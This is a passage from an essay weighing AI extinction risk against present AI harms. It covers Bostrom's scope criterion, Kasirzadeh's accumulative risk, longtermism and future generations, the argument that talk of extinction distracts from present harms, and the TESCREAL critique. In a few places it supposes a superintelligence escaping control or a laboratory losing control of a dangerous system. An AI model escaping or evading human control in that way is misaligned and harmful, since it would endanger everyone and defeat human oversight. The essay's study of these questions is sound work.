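The Nation's *How to Survive an Apocalypse and Keep Dreaming* suggests that people who have lost their world and survived may have something to offer humanity as it faces existential crises. In Emergence Magazine's *How Indigenous Peoples Are Fighting the Apocalypse*, an Indigenous writer tries to understand how these peoples, now threatened by climate change, persisted through colonisation. Both pieces, like Whyte's work, are about dangers other than AI. The histories they describe cannot show that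 AI is destroying any people today, but they do show that a world can end for one people while its neighbours carry on and hardly notice. Whyte remarks that most US citizens have never heard of the Anishinaabe, the group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi.

### The loss of a community and the loss of everyone

An obvious objection is that using "existential" for both the loss of a healthcare plan and the death of eight billion people hides the difference between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that Bostrom classified risks by scope, which is how many people a risk affects, including future generations, and severity, which is how badly it affects each of them. An existential risk is at the extreme of both. Wrongful imprisonment or the forced removal of a whole people can be crushing for those affected,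 but neither has the scope that Bostrom requires. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction in 2023 when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were.

The difference between extinction and other grave harms matters in practice. When an army destroys a community, survivors can rebuild part of what they had, and outsiders can remember it and punish those responsible. After extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this. A right of appeal is a useful safeguard for a wrongly imprisoned man because a court can release him and order compensation, but nobody could appeal after extinction. An official told to reduce "existential risk" in the wide sense would not know whether to pay for legal aid or for defences against engineered viruses.

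Defenders of the wider usage reply that "humanity as a whole" has rarely included everyone. Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" *The End of the World, for Whom?*, written from within the climate justice movement, observes that today's global civilisation was built on the destruction of other civilisations, and that a few white men from a few nations made nearly all the decisions that led to the present danger. Those who spoke for humanity often regarded the destruction of other peoples as necessary for progress. People who now reserve the word "existential" for dangers that also threaten the rich can seem to be doing the same.

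This is a fair complaint about how people have used the idea of humanity, but it does not remove the difference in scope. It is also a reason to be wary of any plan that would save civilisation by sacrificing some of its peoples. The dispute over the word "existential" is easier to settle, because speakers can say whose existence is at stake. "Existential for the Potawatomi" conveys the gravity of what happened to them without suggesting that everyone else died.

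### How present harms could endanger everyone

Harris's last example, citizens who cannot tell fact from fiction, also illustrates the causal claim, because a democracy whose citizens cannot agree on the facts may handle every other danger worse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Most of humanity could survive it, but it might push governments to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones.

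Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask whether AI can be a risk factor without becoming superintelligent. They consider how it changes the information people receive and the relations between states, companies and citizens. A race for military AI could bring two nuclear powers closer to war and tempt developers to skip safety checks. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on action against climate change.

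They judge tension between states the most important of these effects because, in their diagram, it worsens five of the six sources of risk. They are less concerned about surveillance, which contributes only to the risk of a stable repressive regime. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", and they do not estimate whether AI raises existential risk overall, since it might also help people prevent disasters. Even so, the ranking makes it harder to unite the two concerns through the causal claim. Surveillance, which people with little power find hardest to escape, ranks low, and the diagram has no entry for biased hiring or lending, so the claim at best connects existential risk with only some present harms.

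Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and describes a catastrophe that consists largely of such harms. In this "accumulative" existential risk, many smaller disruptions each make society less able to recover from the next, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The usual view is that existential risk from AI is "decisive", meaning that one abrupt event, such as the escape of a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which any single emission is trivial.

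Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and criminals break into homes through internet-connected refrigerators. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer trust officials or the news, so attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into large wars. Society might have recovered from the blackout if years of earlier harms had not made it less resilient.

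The scenario is a thought experiment with invented figures. It also lacks most of the qualities that, according to Singh and Vale, make a risk "sexy" to researchers. They borrow the term from Karin Kuhlemann, who uses it for risks that are easy to picture, arrive suddenly and fit neatly into one academic field. A risk that lacks these qualities may well be understudied, but that is not evidence that it is large.

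Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to Covid, which began as an outbreak in one region and became a global emergency. Covid is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies recovered from it, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent. Close connections also let unharmed regions send help. Whyte's examples make the objection less comforting, though, because many Indigenous societies in the Americas did not recover from their destruction, even though humanity as a whole did.

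### One chain, link by link

The causal claim is easier to judge by tracing a single chain of events. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen supply most of the steps in one that starts with recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and ends with a pandemic.

Good evidence supports the first step. Companies that depend on advertising set their software to keep people watching, and it promotes content that stirs up emotions, especially anger. Propagandists can exploit this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded people and then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

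Next, such content has to divide society and erode trust in government. The evidence for this step is weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere, but say only that social media "arguably" drove it. People gathered in echo chambers before the internet, and a government can also lose trust by governing badly.

The next step in the argument is that distrust weakens the response to an emergency. This is plausible, and Covid gave some indication of it. Quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if enough people accept them, and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media during the pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how many people died as a result.

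A much deadlier disease then follows, perhaps because someone has used AI to design it. They call this possibility "admittedly speculative". Kasirzadeh mentions research by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals into whether machine learning could help design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. That research is a warning about misuse, but a poison does not spread from person to person as a virus does.

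Finally, the pandemic has to end civilisation beyond recovery, and not only kill hundreds of millions of people. This is conjecture.

The chain therefore gets weaker as it moves from harms people already suffer toward an existential outcome. If each of the last four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all four would follow only once in 16 times. Kasirzadeh could fairly answer that this calculation leaves out other routes, since many different harms cause distrust, and distrust also hampers the response to wars and cyberattacks. Her case depends on such interactions, but nobody has yet measured them, and she lists the models, thresholds and early warning signs as work still to do.

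A shorter route is through AI surveillance. Governments of every kind, including democracies, have adopted it, and one of them could use it to stop any opposition from organising. Buolamwini says in the podcast that once the cameras are up, a country is "one line of code away" from a surveillance state, unless resistance, laws and real penalties prevent it. The spread of the technology is well documented, but it is again conjecture that such a regime could become permanent and worldwide, as an existential catastrophe would require.

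### What would follow if the causal claim is right

If even some of these routes are real, work against certain present harms would also reduce existential risk. Rules that curb disinformation would protect the people it targets today and might also leave societies better prepared for a pandemic. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would then have a reason to support such rules, so the two concerns would not be wholly separate.

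Even if reducing today's harms lowers existential risk, other work may lower it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a severe engineered pandemic in the next 50 years is 10 per cent. Such a pandemic would have a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation if people trusted their institutions, and a 2 per cent chance if they did not. The existential risk is then 0.1 per cent with trust and 0.2 per cent without it. In a distrustful society, a campaign against disinformation that restored a fifth of the lost trust would lower the risk from 0.2 to 0.18 per cent. Checks on synthetic DNA orders that halved the chance of a pandemic would lower it from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, five times the reduction. If both cost the same, someone who only wanted to reduce existential risk should pay for the checks. If the checks stopped only one pandemic in 20, the campaign would be the better choice.

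Kasirzadeh wants researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms build up as to how a superintelligence might fail. Social harms are worth studying because they might accumulate, but justifying equal attention takes a further argument about how large the accumulative risk is, how neglected it is and how much the research would achieve.

Campaigners against present harms also have reason to be wary of relying on this connection. If better models showed that biased facial recognition does nothing to endanger civilisation, those who had defended reform as a way to prevent extinction would lose their argument, even though the young father in Harris's speech would still be wrongly imprisoned.

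## Are future people a group without a voice?

The young father in Harris's speech can appeal, and his family can campaign for him. People who will be born in 2300 cannot vote, bargain, sue or protest now, although decisions about AI may determine how they live, or whether anyone is alive at all. If that makes them a marginalised group, the continuity argument has a second version, in which reducing existential risk protects people who have no voice yet as well as poor and excluded people alive today.

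### The comparison with abolitionists and feminists

The philosopher William MacAskill is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Jecker and colleagues report that he compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Many of those campaigners died decades before their causes succeeded, and people today are grateful to them. MacAskill expects future people to be just as grateful to anyone who protects them now.

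The comparison relies on the idea of a moral circle, the set of beings to whom a person extends moral concern. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, explain that philosophers used it to describe how concern has spread over time, from families and neighbours to strangers, despised groups and animals. For future people, the argument runs:

1. Slaveholders and opponents of votes for women gave some people less weight because of their race or sex.
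2. They were wrong, because neither affects how much a person's suffering matters.
3. A person's date of birth does not affect it either.
4. Therefore it is wrong to give future people less weight because of when they will live.

Toby Ord calls it parochial to favour "a tiny minority of humans" over the far larger number still to be born. MacAskill suggests imagining that you will live every human life in turn, including future ones, and asking what you would want people to do today.

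Jecker and colleagues reply that abolitionists and feminists fought injustices of their own time and place, on behalf of people who were already enslaved or shut out of politics. Their success also helped the next generation. Longtermists mostly want to prevent the end of humanity. If they fail, the people they hoped to help will never exist. Jecker and colleagues deny that never existing wrongs anyone, though other philosophers disagree.

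This reply is stronger against extinction than against lesser catastrophes. Suppose a company buries toxic waste in a container that will leak in 2150. The leak will poison real people, and the company does wrong now by burying the waste. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for centuries would also have real victims. Someone who campaigns against either is responding to an injustice of her own time, as the abolitionists were.

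Another weakness of the comparison is that future people cannot disown anyone who claims to represent them. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery and became one of the most famous abolitionists, and women led the campaign for women's votes. They could correct allies who misunderstood them. Jecker and colleagues doubt that longtermists are diverse enough to speak for all humanity, and quote Time's 2022 description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. Such a man can safely assume that people in 2300 will want clean water, but he has much less basis for saying what they would want today's poor to give up for them.

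BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) reports the charge that longtermist values are at odds with social justice movements. That charge is awkward for the longtermist argument, which borrows the prestige of two such movements. The essay concedes that future people count, but argues that effective altruists should begin with decent lives for people alive now, global inequalities of wealth and power, and feminist insights into how AI oppresses people.

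The comparison can also insult those who disagree, since it casts anyone who puts today's poor first as the slaveholder. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggest that biomedical treatment might one day make people less biased towards what is near in time. Jecker and colleagues object to a similar assumption in this proposal, that concern for the present is a defect to cure, when that is the point in dispute.

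### Does anyone profit from their silence?

Planters grew rich on the unpaid labour of enslaved people and fought to keep the laws that secured it. Future people seem to be in a different position. They have no vote because they have not been born, and no ruling group shuts them out for gain.

Still, some people do profit from ignoring future people. An oil company sells fuel today and leaves much of the warming to people who will never be its customers. Investors in a reckless AI company could collect their returns within a few years, while the damage from a catastrophe could last for generations. *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's experiment on how people treat the groups that come after them. When each participant decided freely, a selfish minority was enough to make cooperation with later groups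 collapse. When participants voted and the result bound everyone, a majority willing to cooperate could restrain that minority, and cooperation lasted.

Even so, there are two reasons not to call future people oppressed. The first is that their exclusion doesn't have to be enforced and can't be ended. A parliament could abolish slavery or give women the vote, and the people it freed could then defend their own interests, but it can only appoint a living person to speak for someone born in 2300. The second is that almost everyone alive gains something from leaving problems to the future. If gaining from future people's silence made someone an oppressor, the word would apply to a poor smallholder in Malawi who cooks with charcoal as well as to an oil company.

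Future people have less leverage than any oppressed group. Planters needed the people they enslaved, who could run away, work slowly or revolt. People in 2300 can do nothing comparable because, as Law and colleagues point out, influence runs only from the present to the future. So "voiceless" describes them well, but "marginalised" fits only loosely. They lack power because of when they will live, not because of poverty or discrimination, and some of them will inherit great wealth.

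Future people's lack of a voice has practical effects. Law (2025) writes in *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future* that most countries, including the United States, have no comprehensive measures to safeguard future generations, although concern for them tends to cross political divides.

### A bioethics for several generations

One response is to include future people in bioethics, which has long dealt with patients who cannot speak for themselves. In *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) call for a "multigenerational bioethics". Their paper appeared in the same issue of the Journal of Medical Ethics as the criticism by Jecker and colleagues.

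Law and colleagues begin by quoting MacAskill, who writes that future people count, and Émile Torres, who calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". They then explain why critics such as Torres are alarmed. Strong longtermists compare expected benefits by multiplying the size of each benefit by its probability. So many people could live in the future that a slightly lower risk of extinction might outweigh anything that money could do for people alive now. At the extreme, this reasoning could permit or even require people to neglect, harm or destroy large parts of today's humanity if enough future people would benefit. Many critics find that conclusion dangerous and absurd.

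According to a summary on a psychology blog, the three authors want a bioethics that considers future risks and present needs together, addresses present injustice and draws on several ethical frameworks. On this view, nobody has to choose between MacAskill's concern for future people and Torres's concern for the living.

In medicine, that approach settles some cases but not others. When a patient is unconscious, doctors ask what she would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what would be best for her. Only the second question makes sense for future people, and it is sometimes easy to answer. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every cough does her patients little good and helps to breed resistant bacteria that may kill other people decades later. The question is harder when both generations have a strong claim. If a hospital can pay for dialysis now or for research that may prevent deaths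 in 2150, a duty to consider every generation does not settle how to divide the money.

### Do longtermists care less about people today?

Many critics suspect that people who think about the far future care less about those already here. Christine Emba made this criticism in a Washington Post column in 2022. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested it by reanalysing one earlier study and running five new ones, with 4,032 participants in all. They preregistered the new studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

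Syropoulos and colleagues measured longtermism with the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. Participants use a slider from 0 to 100 to respond to seven items, on topics such as preventing extinction and whether action today can improve the future. They respond to each item for four points in time, from 1,000 to a million years ahead. The researchers classed people as longtermists if they scored at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the others. About a quarter qualified, and most of them had presumably never joined a longtermist organisation.

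To measure moral circles they used the Moral Expansiveness Scale. In its full version, participants place 30 entities, such as relatives, members of outgroups (groups they do not belong to), animals and machines, in one of four zones. The zones run from outside the moral boundary, which scores 0, to the inner circle, which scores 3. The first of the new studies, with 693 participants, produced these averages:

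| Who or what participants rated | Longtermists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Members of outgroups today | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| A person living 100 years from now | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| A person living 1,000 years from now | 1.46 | 0.94 |
| A person living 10,000 years from now | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| A person living 100,000 years from now | 1.35 | 0.59 |

Longtermists gave more concern than other participants to every group in the table, including outgroups today. They still placed future people below those outgroups.

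Across all six studies, longtermists' average concern for present entities was 0.37 standard deviations higher than other people's, and their average concern for future entities was 0.77 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen longtermist would show more concern for the present than a randomly chosen non-longtermist about 60 per cent of the time, and more concern for the future about 71 per cent. The difference in concern for the present is modest, but it is in the opposite direction to the one the critics predicted.

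One study, with 521 participants, found no significant difference in concern for present entities, though longtermists were less inclined to dehumanise outgroups. Syropoulos and colleagues suspect the sample was too small, and the difference reappeared when they repeated the study with 1,166 people. In the last study, they tested whether longtermists' concern for the present could be explained by their being better at thinking ahead or waiting for rewards. Longtermism still predicted that concern, but all the factors together explained only 3 per cent of the variation between people.

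The scale also measures something broader than concern for the people AI harms. The three outgroup members in its short version, which some of the studies used, are a person with a mental disability, someone with different religious beliefs and a murderer. People who rate everything generously would also score high on both scales, whatever they thought about poverty or welfare software.

Syropoulos and colleagues concede a more important limit, which is that neither scale, as they used it, makes participants choose between present and future people. They accept that longtermists might put the future first if forced to choose, and that fewer people might count as longtermists if the items mentioned a sacrifice. They also acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, and that committed members of the movement may differ from people who score high on a questionnaire.

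*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that last gap with a study of 119 self-described effective altruists, though not all effective altruists are longtermists. Compared with similar members of the public, they expressed more concern for stigmatised people and outgroups, and less for their own friends and family. They were also more willing, by almost a full standard deviation, to accept harming a few people for the benefit of many. Jecker and colleagues had warned that theories which aim for the greatest good can justify sacrificing living people for a distant goal. Agreeing with statements on a questionnaire is very different from sacrificing anyone, but the finding suggests that people can combine wide concern for others with a willingness to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many.

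### When concern is limited

Moral concern may be limited, so that more for one group means less for another. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026), a set of 15 studies that first circulated as a preprint, tested participants both with this limit and without it. Future generations came last either way, below human outgroups and parts of nature that already receive little concern. The paper reports the same ranking among people who usually care deeply about the future. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of five studies with 1,652 participants, also found a bias towards the present.

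This partly supports MacAskill's picture, since most people leave future generations at or beyond the edge of their moral circle. However, a low rank does not prove injustice. Murderers rank low too, and a participant may rank future people low because she doubts that anyone will be alive in 10,000 years, or that she could help them. The ranking is reassuring for critics who fear that the public will abandon the poor for the far future.

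People can be led to care more about future generations. In three studies with 8,775 participants, Law and colleagues asked some people to imagine leading a committee that protects future generations, and others to work through a thought experiment adapted from MacAskill's book. Both exercises raised concern for future people. When participants could only show more concern for some people by showing less for others, they took it from members of their own groups. A well-off participant may therefore take no concern away from marginalised people, but someone whose relatives and neighbours are poor would, because her own group is marginalised.

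Wealth is related to concern for the future in other ways. In the poverty research, Law and colleagues found that, among 144 countries, poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on measures of concern for future generations and farsighted policy. In a survey of 123,502 people in 34 countries, people who ranked themselves higher in society felt more obliged to make sacrifices for future lives. Law and colleagues conclude that reducing poverty now may increase concern for the future, so the two aims could support each other.

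An experiment with 1,264 Americans makes that conclusion less certain. Participants randomly given more resources passed on more to future generations, but not a larger share of what they had, so the larger amounts do not show that they cared more. The surveys also fit the critics' argument fairly well, because they suggest that people with fewer urgent problems find it easier to care about distant generations. Law and colleagues stress that they do not blame the poor for this, and that favouring immediate needs can be a reasonable strategy when life is unpredictable.

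Future people may have more supporters than those supporters realise. In 2026 Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos described in The Conversation two surveys of a total of 1,000 American adults. In one, people reported their own views, and on average extended at least some moral concern to about 28 future generations, or 700 years. In the other, a different group guessed that the average American's concern would stop after about 21 generations. People also wanted society and government to consider 16 or 17 generations when making decisions, but expected others to support only about 13. Law and Syropoulos suggest that people who think their view is unusual may keep quiet about it, which would give future people even less of a voice in politics.

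The low ranking and the 700 years of concern are compatible, because people can include future generations in their moral circle and still place them at its edge. People can also tell a researcher that suffering in the year 2700 matters without giving anything up. Law and Syropoulos conducted nearly all of this research, much of it online with Americans, so independent teams still need to repeat it.

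### Concern does not show where the money goes

The study of effective altruists allows a limited comparison between attitudes and actions. Participants made 16 choices between a charity that did more good and one that did less, and the researchers paid out $1 according to one of the choices. Effective altruists with wider moral circles chose the charity that did more good more often. But the width of their circles did not predict how much of their money or time they said they gave to good causes. Law and colleagues suggest that broad values may have more influence on which causes effective altruists favour than on how much they give.

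Someone with a wide moral circle can still choose to spend less on people who are badly off today. Jecker and colleagues report that MacAskill concedes this, since longtermism supports moving resources from causes such as global poverty to preventing existential risk. He can reach that view without caring less about the poor if he gives everyone equal weight and thinks that far more people will live in the future.

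The averages in the table show that ranking future people lower would do little to stop large numbers of them from outweighing people alive today. Nobody designed the scale for such calculations, but if the scores were used as weights, the average longtermist would prefer helping four people 100,000 years from now to helping three members of an outgroup today. The average non-longtermist would need eight future people to prefer helping them over the same three. People who work to prevent extinction hope to protect billions, so anyone who believed they could, and simply multiplied the weights by the number of people helped, would fund them first, however much she cared about people whom AI harms today.

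## Does talk of extinction take public attention from present harms?

The distraction argument does not depend on anyone's view of future people. A newspaper editor who has never thought about future generations may still put a warning of extinction on the front page because it is frightening, and have no space left for a report on welfare software. If that happens often, people wrongly accused because of the software lose publicity that might have helped them.

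Experts worried about this before ChatGPT made AI daily news. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant from the arts and humanities said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories about how superintelligence might emerge. The participant added that these stories make the subject easy to talk about but do not make it the greatest risk.

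### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the argument from the media and rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
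   - AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second is doubtful. Investors could put more money into AI without anyone paying less attention to biased software. Critics have a stronger argument if they explain how one subject takes attention from another:

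1. Journalists and the public can attend to only a few subjects at a time.
2. Warnings of extinction attract a large share of that attention, because they are vivid and powerful people repeat them.
3. Some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Harms last longer when fewer people know about them.
5. Therefore, warnings of extinction make present harms last longer.

Few people would dispute step 1. Step 3 is harder to establish, because people who read about superintelligence might otherwise have read about football or a distant war, and they may even learn about discrimination from the same coverage. The argument also doesn't settle whether extinction risk deserves the attention it takes from present harms. If Hubinger's estimate of the risk is right, an editor has good reason to lead with extinction, although doing so doesn't help the wrongly accused family.

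### Headlines that crowd out documented harms

Jecker and colleagues argue that talking about existential risk is itself risky, because the topic easily grabs headlines and people then give it too much weight and neglect immediate threats. They open with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, who decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. A lion stops the animals before they all run into the sea.

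As an example of a neglected harm, Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. Other people suffer because AI developers have no data about them. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lack internet access, generates none. Jecker and colleagues add that fear of AI draws attention away from its benefits, such as new antibiotics, and from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

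These harms deserve attention, but Jecker and colleagues do not measure how much coverage the harms received before and after the warnings of extinction. In a 2023 Nature poll of 1,600 scientists, which they cite, 58 per cent said that AI tools can entrench bias in data, which suggests that some people kept present harms in mind. The poll was about AI in science, though, and scientists probably notice such problems more than most newspaper readers do. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, so they object only to its share of attention.

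Reports of present harms compete for public attention with excitement about AI as well as with fear of it. According to *WHO and artificial intelligence*, academic writing and public debate largely repeat "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent or able to transform society. "Weak" narratives, which describe what a specific application does, get less attention. A report on a welfare agency's software would therefore still have to compete with excitement about AI if nobody mentioned extinction.

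### What companies gain

Some critics think the distraction benefits the companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June 2023 that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulators need to solve. Critics were still making this argument in 2026. Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, an extract from a BBC article, gives both the argument and technology leaders' reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the same article, in which the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", said that companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

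Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop this view in their book *The AI Con*. In passages quoted by Religion News Service, they write that nearly all "AI doomers" think AI development is good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. They accept that some people who sign warnings are sincere but say others are running a con. In a KQED interview, they discussed their claim that people who promote AI and people who fear it are two sides of the same coin.

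AI companies might benefit from talk of extinction. A chief executive's warning that the next model could end the world may attract investors, as O'Connell observed, and may also persuade legislators that only the company's own experts understand the model. Swoboda and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who adds that companies can present themselves as careful about safety while they escape pressure over the damage they already do.

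Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this happened. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company that exaggerates danger takes a risk, since frightened voters may demand strict laws. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, not to exploit fear of future ones.

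That inference is weak. A company might like the public to hear about a future superintelligence that makes its research sound impressive, but still not want regulators to hear about its careless testing.

But company interests cannot explain all the warnings. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for Time, Brauner and Chan reply that most people who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk were academics who do not work for industry. Both helped to write the statement and collect signatures. The theory also does not fit Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of corporate power, who hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark as a speaker. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised him for it on their podcast, in the episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. They could answer that he helps the companies without meaning to, but then they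 have to show what effect his panel had, whatever his motives.

### Who decides which risks count

A 2023 Nature editorial, summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, criticised talk of doomsday for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Jecker and colleagues see the same problem in the technology industry and in effective altruism, the movement that includes MacAskill and Ord. In 2021, men made up nearly three-quarters of the US workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and white people made up close to two-thirds. Jecker and colleagues warn that people with similar backgrounds can mistake a shared opinion for an obvious truth because nobody around them challenges it. A group may also underestimate how bad it is to lose benefits to a computer error if none of its members has experienced it.

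*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people and institutions in the global North for treating existential risk as the most important danger. It points to countries such as Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage even before large language models. It also reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

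The House of Lords example complicates the critics' case, though. The near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. That list leaves out underpaid Kenyan content moderators and people wrongly accused by a welfare agency's software. The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately capture what AI could do to the global South either. Politicians can stop focusing on extinction and still overlook marginalised groups if the same people choose the next subject.

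### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Gebru and Torres think the problem lies in the beliefs of those who set the agenda. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four involve hopes or expectations of enhancing humans, settling space and creating minds superior to ours. Rationalism here means a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.

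*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises Gebru and Torres's thesis about the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that much of the motivation for AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people building it. They say this results in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. The page also cites the writer Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks these beliefs overshadow a more important conversation about whom AI systems include and exclude.

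Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both expect AI to determine humanity's future. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to enhance anyone or settle space. Like Bristow and colleagues, Brennan traces much of the dispute to disagreement about facts.

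Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, so forecasts of extinction have to be judged on the evidence. Francis Galton, for example, coined the word "eugenics" but also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software.

Background matters more when the public cannot check experts' reasoning and has to rely on their judgement. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on their credibility. The claim about present attitudes could meet that condition, because if the people who build AI look down on the poor, they are bad judges of which harms are serious. But that wouldn't show that their systems are safe, and Torres does not think they are. According to Brennan, Torres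 supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### What it costs to ignore a warning

People who argue that talk of extinction is a distraction usually count only what those suffering present harms lose when attention goes to extinction. Something is also lost when an editor chooses a welfare story over an investigation of safety testing at an AI laboratory, and the loss would be very large if the laboratory were about to lose control of a dangerous system.

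Price, a philosopher, wrote his article in reply to the Nature editorial, whose headline told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 NASA overrode engineers who warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded and killed seven people. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk of a failure that could kill eight billion people should certainly be no higher than the risk in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

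Price's rule gives Nature's editors a strong reason not to dismiss existential risk unless they have very good evidence, but it does not settle how many pages they should give the subject. Price wants researchers and policymakers to deal with present and future risks together, and concedes that they have to choose how to spend limited time and money. His rule also depends on trust in the experts who raise the alarm, and critics of the industry say the public should not trust them.

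Brauner and Chan argue that nobody has to choose between addressing extinction risk and present harms, because the two share common causes. One cause is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems behave as intended. They describe a program meant to direct healthcare to the patients with the greatest need. It measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly with little accountability. For example, the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

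Their argument is about causes, so it does not directly address the complaint about attention. A person can read a great deal about superintelligence and never hear of the Dutch families. But Brauner and Chan describe those families in an article about extinction, which shows that one article can cover both subjects.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

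Participants in three groups read five headlines and their opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

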